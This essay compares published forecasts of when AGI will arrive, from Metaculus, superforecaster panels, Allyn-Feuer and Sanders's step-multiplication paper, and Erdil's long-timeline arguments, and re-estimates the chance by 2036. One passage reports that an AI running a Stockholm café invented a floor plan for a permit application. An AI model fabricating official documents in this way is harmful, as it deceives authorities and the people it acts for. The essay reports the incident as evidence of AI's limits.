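### How far to trust a platform

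Metaculus has a mixed record on AI. In 2023, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a forecast that weakly general AI would arrive in January 2026. It didn't, and the median forecast has moved about twenty months later. Some XPT forecasters had already argued that Metaculus was too optimistic about technology.

After a critic described its yes-or-no AI predictions as little better than chance, Metaculus reviewed its AI forecasts and reported a Brier score of 0.207. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25. A forecaster who knew only that 29% of the events would happen, and gave each one a 29% chance, would score about the same as Metaculus. The site's users did better on questions that ask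 for a number, which is encouraging for a question about a date.

The incentives are also weak. A user who forecasts AGI in 2036 must wait up to ten years for a score, and can meanwhile gain attention or agreement by following the crowd. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) similarly argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments give feedback on long-run questions too slowly for people to improve. Users also choose which questions to answer, and those who find AGI far-fetched have little reason to forecast it.

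Another problem, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, is that platforms often resolve questions on technicalities. A forecaster who wants a good score has to predict how the administrators will read the rules as well as what AI will do. For a question that involves a Ferrari kit, this could change the forecast date by years.

Generalist forecasters have other weaknesses. They find similar cases, work out how often the event happened and adjust from there. This works well for elections because there have been many of them. AGI has no such record, so the answer depends on which cases seem similar, and people who don't follow the research can't easily tell when an old pattern has stopped applying. Karger offers this as the main reason for trusting specialists when a field is changing quickly. The opposite argument is that specialists may be too excited about their own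 field to judge it well. Karger doesn't think the truth has to lie between the two groups' forecasts, since both could be wrong in the same direction.

Skilled forecasters disagree about the probability. In January 2023, less than three months after the XPT closed, the small forecasting team Samotsvety gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. A straight line between the first two gives about 41% by 2036. Their AGI had to pass an adversarial Turing test against a highly able person who could consult experts, which is at least as hard as the test in the XPT's definition of advanced AI. Yet the XPT's superforecasters gave advanced AI about a 6 or 7% chance by 2036.

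The launch of one product, ChatGPT, between the two forecasts shouldn't move a careful forecaster from 7% to 41%. Under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, one commenter gives reasons for preferring each group. The XPT had more forecasters and rewarded them for accuracy. Samotsvety's members had probably spent longer on the subject and knew more about the technology, although the commenter admits that this is a guess. AI developments since then have fit Samotsvety's forecast better, but its 31% for 2030 is also still unresolved.

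### Superforecasters in 2026

The superforecasters on LEAP's panel, polled this spring, gave AGI an 80% chance before 2100, with a median date of 2047 if it happens. Together, these forecasts imply a 40% chance by 2047. If the yearly chance starts at zero and grows steadily, the chance by 2036 is about 12%; if the yearly chance stays constant, it is about 20%. As with LEAP's experts, multiplying two medians is only approximate, and the true median probability could be somewhat lower.

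LEAP's definition requires AI to beat most professionals in every office job, which is much harder than passing a Turing test and learning a video game. Yet LEAP's superforecasters expect AI to meet that definition sooner than the 2022 group expected advanced AI. The two groups may include different people, so we can't be sure how much any individual's view changed. But superforecasters gave the clearest low forecast, and their median is now probably above ten percent.

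The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters gave AI a 31.5% chance of ranking at least as high as agriculture on Nate Silver's scale of technological importance by 2040. That implies roughly 18 to 24% by 2036. The level they most often considered most likely rose from a "technology of the decade", like credit cards, in 2025 to a "technology of the century", like electricity, nine months later.

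Superforecasters are also no longer the more sceptical group. They now expect AGI three years earlier than LEAP's experts do. In February, they expected AI to beat their score on ForecastBench, the institute's test comparing AI with superforecasters, by 2028, while the experts said 2030 and the public said 2033. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported later this year that AI had probably matched them already, which made the superforecasters' estimate the closest of the three.

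Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) warned in advance against overinterpreting such a result. The human score dates from 2024, many of the questions are about weather, sport or share prices, and developers can keep entering AI systems until one scores well by chance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in their reputation, but many of the superforecasters had raised the same objections.

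Top forecasters still seem to expect too little of AI. This summer, according to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Todd reports that AI solved one in September, and also found that superforecasters had underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts had. Alexander calls AI an anomaly because forecasting methods that work everywhere else keep failing there, though he notes that some experts don't agree there is a problem.

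If the error continues, 12 to 20% is too low. Correcting the figure by any fixed amount would be risky, because the misses were about tests, mathematics and revenue, and superforecasters could be right that AI will take much longer to work reliably across every office job. Their forecasts of economic growth have hardly changed. In the Chicago Fed study, their median forecast for American growth in the late 2040s was still 2.5% a year.

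## Estimates made by multiplying required steps

A forecaster can list the steps a distant event requires, estimate the chance of each step assuming the earlier ones succeed, and multiply these chances to get the probability of the event. The most thoroughly worked-out forecast of this kind, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), gives a probability of 0.4%, one of the lowest published for advanced AI.

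Neither author dismisses AI. Ari Allyn-Feuer ran AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI and has won several forecasting prizes. They wrote the paper for Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest. The contest's judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%.

### The ten steps

The contest's definition of AGI was strict, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders read it strictly. To qualify, AI had to be doing nearly all valuable work by 2043, on a large scale, for no more than $25 an hour, including the cost of training the AI and of any robot body it needed. An AI with human-level intelligence that wrote well-cited scientific papers but cost too much to run widely would not count.

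| Step | Probability | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Developers invent the algorithms | 60% | AI had not replaced drivers or radiologists after years of investment |
| AI learns faster than people | 40% | Some skills take people decades of practice, one attempt after another |
| AI costs less than $25 an hour to run | 16% | Matching the brain would have cost at least $250,000 an hour in 2023 |
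| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% | The world might need 40 million a year |
| Companies build enough chip factories and power plants | 46% | A chip factory takes three to five years to build |
| Regulation causes no decisive delay | 70% | Governments would fear unemployment and unrest |
| AI causes no decisive delay | 90% | Advanced AI might itself advise people to slow down |
| War causes no decisive delay | 70% | China might invade Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from |
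| Pandemics cause no decisive delay | 90% | Engineered viruses are getting easier to make |
| Depressions cause no decisive delay | 95% | A depression could dry up investment |

The probabilities of the required steps multiply to a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that if it did arrive by then, it would more likely than not come in the last five years, which leaves less than 0.2% for the period up to the end of 2036.

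The lowest figure, 16%, depends on an estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. This is at least ten thousand times Cotra's assumption, mainly because real neurons are much more complicated than artificial ones. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, did about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and cost roughly $2.50 an hour, so matching the brain would have taken 100,000 to a million H100s.

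Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected chips to provide 10 to 100 times more computing per dollar. The rest of the saving had to come from AI that needs far less computing than a brain. They were very unsure how much it would need, so they gave equal probability to each of ten ranges, from under a hundred-thousandth of a brain's computing to over a hundred thousand times as much as a brain's. In some combinations of chip and AI, the cost is almost exactly $25 an hour. Their estimate of 16% excludes these combinations, and including them would raise it to about 25%.

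### What it takes to reach ten percent

Ten equal probabilities multiply to ten percent if each is about 79%. The product is 35% if each is 90%, and only 3% if each is 70%. Raising each of the paper's ten figures by ten percentage points, stopping at 100%, gives 2.3%, which is nearly six times the original product but still below ten percent.

The multiplication is correct only if each probability takes full account of the earlier successes. Steps often succeed together, because whatever makes one easier also helps with the others. Suppose AI needs five technical advances, and we give even odds to fast and slow progress. Each advance has a 90% chance if progress is fast and a 30% chance if it is slow, so any one of them, taken alone, has a 60% chance. Multiplying 60% by itself five times gives 8%, but the true chance of all five is:

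0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 30%

Each completed step is evidence that progress is fast, so it should raise the probability of the next. The correct probabilities for the five steps, each assuming the earlier ones succeeded, are 60%, 75%, 84%, 88% and 89%, which multiply to about 30%. A forecaster who uses 60% for every step gets about 8%.

For steps that succeed or fail together, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest keeping the probability of the least likely step and setting the others to 100%. The following table applies this rule and some other changes to their figures.

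| Change | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Nothing delays AGI from outside (no war, regulation and so on) | 1.1% |
| Running costs and robots no longer matter | 4% |
| The five technical steps stand or fall together | 6% |
| The technical steps do, and so do the five possible delays | 11% |

The last two rows are extreme, since nobody thinks pandemics and regulation always occur together. But even if the steps were quite strongly linked, the forecast would stay below ten percent unless some of the estimates for individual steps were also too low.

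### The multiple-stage fallacy

The main objection to these estimates is that they commit what Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". If we list enough stages, we can make almost anything look unlikely, including things that have already happened. People tend to underestimate the probability of the later stages and forget other routes to the same outcome.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves discuss how multiplying steps can make an estimate too low. Their example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by treating the race as six hurdles with even odds at each. A candidate who had cleared five of them would have had much better than even odds at the sixth.

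They think they avoided the mistake because they described the steps broadly enough to cover many kinds of AI and assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than we do today. They also reran the framework for 2100 and got 41%. The 2100 result is a fair reply to anyone who says that such a framework can only give tiny numbers, but it doesn't show that the probabilities for 2043 are right.

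A commenter on the forum where the paper was posted objected to treating every step as a requirement. If a student has an even chance of scoring above average on each of five exams, and the results are unrelated, the chance of being above average on all five is about 3%. The chance that the student's total is above average is 50%, because a good result on one exam can make up for a bad one on another. In the same way, a better algorithm can make up for a shortage of chips.

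Sanders answered that he and Allyn-Feuer had used conditional probabilities, and had averaged over a wide range of computing needs when they estimated the chance of having enough chips. That accounts for part of the trade-off between algorithms and computing, but they still multiplied by a separate 60% probability for the algorithms. The commenter couldn't work out what that figure meant if it didn't depend on how much computing was available.

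Another commenter pointed out that the list includes five things that could delay AGI and nothing that could speed it up. He added three: an international race, scientific breakthroughs by an expensive superhuman AI, and a surge of investment. If each has a 5% chance of putting AGI back on schedule, the total rises from 0.4% to about 14%, or to about 3% if each has a 1% chance. Sanders called it "very reasonable" to include such events and agreed that they lead to much higher numbers. He also accepted that the estimated risk from a war over Taiwan might be too high, since a world that had vastly expanded chip production would depend less on the island.

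After these concessions, it is hard to accept the paper's claim that the result has a large margin for error.

### The steps since 2023

The estimate of running costs fits later evidence worst. Anthropic's computing bill of nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 would rent about 1.8 million H100s for the quarter at $2.50 an hour each. If each running copy of a model needed as much computing as the paper's estimate for a brain, Anthropic could run between 2 and 18 copies at once, or fewer than a hundred after allowing for better chips. It serves far more customers than that, with models that can do programming tasks that take people many hours.

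The cost of running these models is no longer a serious obstacle for much of the work people do at a computer. It could still be one for other work, because the abilities they still lack might need much more computing. Sanders made this argument about self-driving cars, which use little computing but handled unfamiliar situations badly.

Investment in chips and power has also exceeded Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's expectations. They thought that 100 gigawatts of new power plants could easily cost $1 trillion, far more than any private investment in history. Five technology companies are on course to invest about three quarters of that sum in 2026 alone, and their spending has grown by almost 50% a year since 2022. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 50% chance that chip production could grow by 36% a year for fifteen years, and a 10% chance that it could grow by 58%. But spending is an imperfect measure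 of chip production, and its growth may be hard to sustain beyond about 2030.

Recent progress has only partly answered whether AI must learn as slowly as people do. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders worried that if it must, developers might invent it by 2043 and still have no AI chemists or lawyers until 2073. AI has since solved a major open problem in mathematics without decades of practice, but a computer can check a proof at once. Sanders's examples of slow learning were swimming instructors and chief executives, who depend on feedback from other people. METR's recent tests suggest that AI is still much weaker on work that can't be scored automatically.

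The same goes for algorithms. The paper argued that something fundamental was missing because AI was unreliable outside narrow tasks. AI can now do far more than it could when the paper was written, but by METR's measure it is still highly reliable only on very short tasks.

The remaining steps are unresolved. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated that a robot lasting 20,000 hours could cost up to $200,000, or $10 an hour, which they thought achievable. Making 40 million of them a year would be harder, and no manufacturer is close to that rate. China has not invaded Taiwan and no government has stopped the development of more capable AI, but either could still happen before 2036.

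### Recalculating for automated science

Karnofsky's milestone needs fewer of these steps. AI could automate most scientific work without costing less than a cleaner, and people could carry out experiments for it until robots improved. Suppose we leave out robots and give running costs and chip supply a 90% chance each. We keep the authors' 60% for algorithms and 40% for learning, although they chose those figures for 2043. Finally, we count the risk of outside delays over ten years instead of twenty, assuming it is the same every year:

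0.6 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.61 ≈ 12%

With the full twenty years of risk, the result is 7%. If we raise the probability for algorithms to 75% and for learning to 60% because of recent progress, the ten-year version gives 22%. These aren't precise forecasts, but they show that the 0.4% came largely from requirements that don't apply to automated science and from an outdated view of running costs.

A forecaster could still use this method to defend a figure below ten percent by arguing that AI will remain poor at work that is hard to check or that governments are likely to step in. The argument would then depend mostly on those one or two doubts and little on the other steps.

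The main strength of decomposition is its openness. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders explained every figure and published a calculator for changing the figures, so critics could find the weak points quickly. No single input determines their result, since it would rise only to 2.5% even if the step on running costs were certain.

The method's record is much less reassuring. Businesses successfully use it to predict how many visitors to a website will buy something, but they can measure each step on thousands of customers. Commenters found too few technology forecasts made this way to judge how well it works there, and most of Sanders's own successes were on questions that closed within months or a few years. Reasonable people can also disagree about which steps to list. Adding three unlikely events raised the estimate from 0.4% to 14%, so the method is too sensitive to distinguish a 5% chance from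 a 15% chance.

### Two other sceptical forecasts

Another entry to the contest started from existing forecasts and reached a much higher figure. Its author took estimates by Cotra, Karnofsky, Davidson and their colleague Joseph Carlsmith, adjusted them to 2043, and got a weighted average of 24.8%. They then lowered this for obstacles such as recessions and cheap labour abroad, and raised it for possible advances such as new kinds of AI. The final central estimate was 13.9%, with a range of 7 to 21%.

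If that chance builds up evenly from 2023, it reaches just under 10% by the end of 2036. The definition was somewhat looser than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's, since lasting world growth of 6% a year would have met it. But the starting figure is hardly an independent check on Karnofsky's, because all four estimates came from Open Philanthropy and one was his own.

A forum post from 2025 gave AGI less than a 0.1% chance by 2032, without dividing the problem into steps. Its author argued that language models mostly memorise, that companies gain little from them, and that making them bigger was bringing smaller improvements. The author concluded that AGI would need a new kind of AI, which would take more than seven years to develop. One reader replied that language models themselves had gone from a couple of obscure papers in 2018 to solving olympiad mathematics in seven years. The author answered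 that language models still weren't AGI.

In the same discussion, the author agreed that an AI able to read the mathematical literature and produce new proofs would have had a genuinely new idea. AI was doing this within about a year. The doubts about reliability and economic value have held up better, since most firms still report no effect on productivity. The author never stated how much each argument contributed to the 0.1%, so nobody can work out what the figure should be now that one has failed.

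## Longer timelines within the AI forecasting community

Some professional AI forecasters know the short-timeline models well and still expect a long wait. The best known is Ege Erdil, who worked at Epoch AI before co-founding Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median of about twenty years for AI that can do all remote work and about a 30% chance that it would arrive within ten years. Even his probability for the mid-2030s is therefore far above ten percent.

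### What their medians imply for 2036

Erdil and Matthew Barnett compared their forecasts in a March 2025 podcast. Both then worked at Epoch AI, where Erdil's dates were the latest and Barnett's were among the earliest. Erdil and his Mechanize co-founder Tamay Besiroglu gave further dates in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A year later, the philosopher Toby Ord published his own distribution in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*.

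| Forecaster | Milestone | Median | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, March 2025 | Economy grows more than 5% a year for a couple of years | About 2060 | About 20% |
| Erdil, March 2025 | AI can do every job that could be done remotely | About 2055 | About 25% |
| Erdil, April 2025 | AI can do all remote work | About 2045 | About 33% |
| Besiroglu, 2025 | The same | 2040 or 2041 | About 40% |
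| Ord, March 2026 | AI doubles the pace of science and technology, and could take over the world if it were misaligned | 2038 | About 45% |
| Barnett, March 2025 | Economy grows more than 5% a year for a couple of years | 2035 to 2040 | 43–55% |

The last column is an estimate. Erdil's 33% extends his published 30% by less than two years. Ord gave a one-in-five chance within five years, and a straight line from there to his median gives about 45%. The other rows assume that each forecaster's uncertainty, relative to the length of the wait, is the same as Erdil's was in April 2025.

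### How wide a forecast has to be

Suppose a forecaster in December 2026 has a median of twenty years, or the end of 2046. If her uncertainty about the wait follows a lognormal curve, then:

chance within t years = Φ(ln(t/m) / σ)

Here m is the median wait, σ sets the curve's width, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. With ten years left and σ equal to 1, the chance is Φ(−0.69), or 24%. The next table keeps her median and changes only the width.

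| σ | Range that she is 80% sure of | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.32 (Erdil's, from his two published figures) | 2030 to 2135 | 30% |
| 1 | 2032 to 2098 | 24% |
| 0.67 | 2035 to 2074 | 15% |
| 0.54 | 2036 to 2066 | 10% |
| 0.42 | 2038 to 2061 | 5% |

A sceptic can go below ten percent on this curve only if she is more than 90% sure that the AI will exist by 2066, which is an odd position for a sceptic.

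Published forecasts are much wider than hers. At exactly ten percent, her range runs from 10 to 40 years, a ratio of four. Ord's runs from 3 to 100 years, a ratio of 33. Even Kokotajlo, who is known for early dates, had a range from about one year to more than 25. Ord argues in his essay for Forethought that forecasts should be this wide because well-informed people disagree so much. Anyone with a narrow range is assuming that most of their equally informed peers are wrong.

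A forecaster could still get below ten percent with a lopsided distribution. If she had a specific reason to rule out the next ten years, such as a treaty she expected to hold, she could be very unsure about everything after that. A later median also lowers the probability. With a median of 2056, a range from 2036 to 2116 puts ten percent before 2036, and plenty of people are that uncertain. But with a range as wide as Erdil's, even that median puts 20 percent before 2036.

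### Extrapolating revenue

Erdil prefers revenue to benchmarks because nobody knows what test score would show that AI can do a whole job. He estimated that jobs people could do remotely pay about $20 trillion a year worldwide, and asked when AI would earn that much. He used the chip maker Nvidia's sales as his measure of AI revenue, since most companies building AI buy its chips.

Nvidia's sales would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years if they kept growing at the same percentage rate, but would take centuries if they kept rising by the same dollar amount each quarter. Erdil chose a path in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles. He pointed to internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation.

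This was a reasonable way to forecast, but revenue has grown much faster than Erdil expected. He told Barnett that in 2023 he had thought leading AI companies might be earning $30 billion to $100 billion a year after ten years. Anthropic alone was earning at a rate of $47 billion a year by May 2026, according to podcast host Rob Wiblin in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* Forecasters with earlier dates also underestimated revenue. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, half the participants expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, yet the median forecast for the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

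We can rerun Erdil's method with newer figures. The $100 billion a year that Todd counted for OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026 is 7.6 doublings short of $20 trillion. Wiblin puts their growth in the first half of the year at an annualised 700%, or one doubling every four months. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 1.43 times as long as the last, as Erdil's slowdown implies, revenue reaches $20 trillion in late 2037. Starting from the slower growth of 2025 gives 2041. Both dates are earlier than Erdil's median, but this calculation uses different companies and assumes that a short period of fast growth is a fair starting point.

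The $20 trillion threshold may also be too high, because it is based on AI earning as much as the workers it replaces. Wiblin describes an analysis of METR's tasks by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which found that AI costs about 3% as much as a person. At that price, AI could do all remote work while earning far less than $20 trillion. Erdil expected AI's cost advantage to shrink as it took on harder work, but the ratio has stayed about the same on METR's longer tasks. Other kinds of remote work might cost much more to automate.

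Erdil also noted that in early 2025, AI earned only about $10,000 a year per H100 chip or equivalent. That was close to average world income per person and had hardly changed since ChatGPT launched. He saw no reason to expect a dramatic rise until AI had automated much of the economy. Wiblin says the world's supply of AI computing triples every year. If so, and if OpenAI and Anthropic are typical of the industry, revenue per unit of computing rose by about 60% in the first half of 2026.

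### The abilities that AI still lacks

Besiroglu told Patel that AI had gained roughly one major ability every three years, first playing complex games, then using language, then reasoning abstractly. He thought it might still need the ability to stay coherent over very long tasks, act independently, and understand images, sound and text together as people do.

If AI gains one of these abilities every three years, it will have all three by 2034. But Besiroglu noted that each earlier ability had also taken about a thousandfold increase in training compute. At 3.6-fold growth a year, a thousandfold increase takes more than five years, so three abilities would take until about 2041. He also thought training compute could grow only another thousandfold to ten-thousandfold before data centres took up a sizeable share of world output. On that view, AI might gain one more ability quickly and then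 slow down. The argument is useful for showing what a late date depends on, but nobody has a principled way to count abilities, and a list of five would give a much later date than a list of two.

Erdil and Besiroglu also rely on Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers find many things easy that people find hard, and the reverse. Movement and the pursuit of goals evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while evolution has had almost no time to improve our ability to do algebra. Erdil says we are too impressed by AI that does mathematics, because few people can do it, and not concerned enough about skills that everyone has. In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude could explain how to get through a cave in the game *Pokémon Red*, but then got stuck in the same cave for days.

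Erdil told Patel that no reasoning model had ever produced a mathematical concept that seemed even slightly interesting to a mathematician, despite having more knowledge than any person. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, partly by using a technique from a distant branch of mathematics. This weakens one of Erdil's examples of what AI couldn't do, but it doesn't contradict the core of his forecast, because he had also said that automating mathematics would do little for the economy.

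Useful coding agents also arrived without any obvious breakthrough in learning on the job, which many people had thought necessary. Wiblin says the best explanation he has seen is that companies used more data and computing power until models made few enough mistakes at each step to finish long projects.

His examples of messier work support Erdil's view much more strongly. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, put AI in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's AI manager hired two baristas and arranged electricity and broadband. It also invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs, although the café can't cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. The shop lost about $30,000 in three months, mostly to rent.

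| Test | Result for the best AI, by mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Well-defined office tasks (GDPval) | AI graders preferred the human's answer less than 5% of the time |
| Running a simulated vending machine business | About $10,000, when a good human player could make more than $60,000 |
| A simulated month of work in fields such as product management | Completed everything in about 3% of tasks |

Most new cafés run by people also fail, so the Stockholm result is less damning than it sounds. AI has also improved at this kind of work, going from "catastrophic failure to mere failure", as Wiblin puts it. Nobody has measured whether the gap between AI's performance on tidy and messy work is shrinking.

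The best models failed on the open-ended parts of Epoch AI's own work too, according to an October 2026 report summarised in Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use*. Testing AI on real work doesn't always lead to late forecasts, though. In February, a researcher at Epoch AI tried AI on tasks from their own job and found its article-writing so poor that they would rather have started again. They still gave even odds that by early 2029 AI would write a publishable article from supplied data, with two rounds of staff comments.

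### Computing power as the limit

Most forecasts of very early dates assume that AI will automate AI research and then improve quickly. Erdil doubts this. He thinks research needs nearly as many different skills as other remote work, so AI is unlikely to automate it much earlier. He also thinks that progress depends on experiments, and that a million automated researchers sharing the same chips would soon lack the computing power to test their ideas. He called his arguments "not very strong" and gave about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithms would improve ten times faster for at least a few months while the supply of computing power no more than doubled.

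Wiblin gives some evidence for the second point. Anthropic's research staff has grown from tens to thousands without a comparable increase in the speed of its research. A researcher told him that a year of PhD work from a decade ago would now take an afternoon, yet the field as a whole has moved at about the same pace. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Phil Trammell describes another limit. Even millions of automated researchers have to divide up their work and recombine the results, and some problems are hard to split.

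People who forecast earlier dates reply mainly by citing METR's October assessment of Anthropic. If AI has already caused most of a doubling in the company's pace, it is speeding up research well before it can do all remote work, which Erdil's first reason would not lead us to expect. The assessment does not refute his second reason, because a doubling while Anthropic was also buying far more computing power is much less than a tenfold speed-up without it.

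Erdil also thinks the world needs time to build enough hardware. He expects AI to need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaces, and assumes that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, all human brains together perform about 8 × 10²⁴ operations a second, which was two thousand times the capacity of Nvidia's data centre chips at the end of 2024. He treats this total as a natural threshold, and calculates that the world could reach about ten times that total in twenty years by spending $10 trillion a year.

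If computing power kept tripling every year, it would match that of all human brains around the end of 2031. Growth will probably slow, because the number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only about 20% a year and AI will be using a huge share of all chips by 2030. But even if growth fell to 50% a year after 2028, computing power would reach that level around the end of 2036. The true requirement may be lower, since remote workers are a minority of all people. Hardware limits are therefore a good reason to doubt dates such as 2028, but less of a reason to doubt 2036.

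### Who has changed their mind

FutureSearch's chart tracks forecasters who published at least two precise dates, so it shows individuals changing their minds rather than one group replacing another.

| Period | Direction |
|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2025 | Most moved earlier, though Besiroglu was an exception |
| During 2025 | Kokotajlo, Lifland, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community moved later; only Todd moved earlier |
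| January to April 2026 | Everyone who changed their forecast moved earlier |

The 2025 revisions are good evidence that these forecasters don't simply bring their dates forward every year. But they read the same news and one another's work, so a shift they all make together is weaker evidence than the same number of independent revisions would be. Forecasters whose views haven't changed also have little reason to publish them again.

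FutureSearch points out that a good forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their own next revision. Barnett made a similar point when he asked Erdil why, if every revision had been towards earlier dates, he didn't make the whole change at once. Erdil replied that he hadn't revised his forecast often enough to show a bias. His median estimate of the time until AI can do all remote work fell from 40 years in November 2023 to 30 in the March 2025 podcast and 20 in the essay a month later, so Barnett's question was fair. Erdil doesn't appear to have published a new median since.

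Other forecasters have shortened their timelines. Wiblin said in July 2026 that the year's evidence had brought his expectations forward by about a year, although he still saw a very real chance of a slower path lasting into the mid-2030s. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post about software engineering, raised its author's probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. The author expected much faster progress on software that is easy to check and needs few new ideas, a distinction sceptics also make.

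*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes more forecasters who changed their forecasts after METR's assessment. Patel, whose interviews helped popularise the idea that AI must first learn on the job, now expects superintelligence by 2030. His earlier median was 2032 for AI that learns a white-collar job as easily as a person does. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants developers to pause. Mowshowitz also found many people who remained sceptical.

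### Disagreements about facts and about definitions

Forecasters' dates differ partly because they are predicting different milestones. Erdil told Patel that he meant "literally everything" that people can do remotely, so one kind of remote job that AI couldn't do would delay his date even if AI had already taken over most research. Barnett expected economic growth above 5% within 10 to 15 years, but his median for 30% growth was about twenty years or slightly longer. He was only 70 to 80% sure that AI as good as people at everything would make the economy grow that fast.

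The same forecast can seem early or late depending on the audience. In a September 2025 Epoch AI podcast, Sevilla and Edelman projected 10% annual economic growth by 2035, about three times the world economy's current rate, and joked that people in AI would call them insane for expecting so little.

Erdil would probably put the chance of Karnofsky's milestone by 2036 close to his 33% for remote work. Automating science doesn't require AI to do every remote job, but it does require laboratory work, which Erdil's milestone leaves out.

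Forecasters would still disagree even if they all used the same definition. As Epoch AI notes, Erdil and Lifland differ mainly over how to interpret benchmarks, so they could both predict every test score correctly and still disagree by decades about when AI will do whole jobs. To resolve this, they would need evidence about whether training on tasks a computer can check also improves judgement on tasks a computer can't check. Wiblin thinks the public knows almost nothing about this, although AI companies may know more.

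Besiroglu said he would change his mind if AI could finish a newly released video game with no guides online. He also said he would change his view considerably if OpenAI's revenue reached $500 billion, but not if it reached $100 billion.
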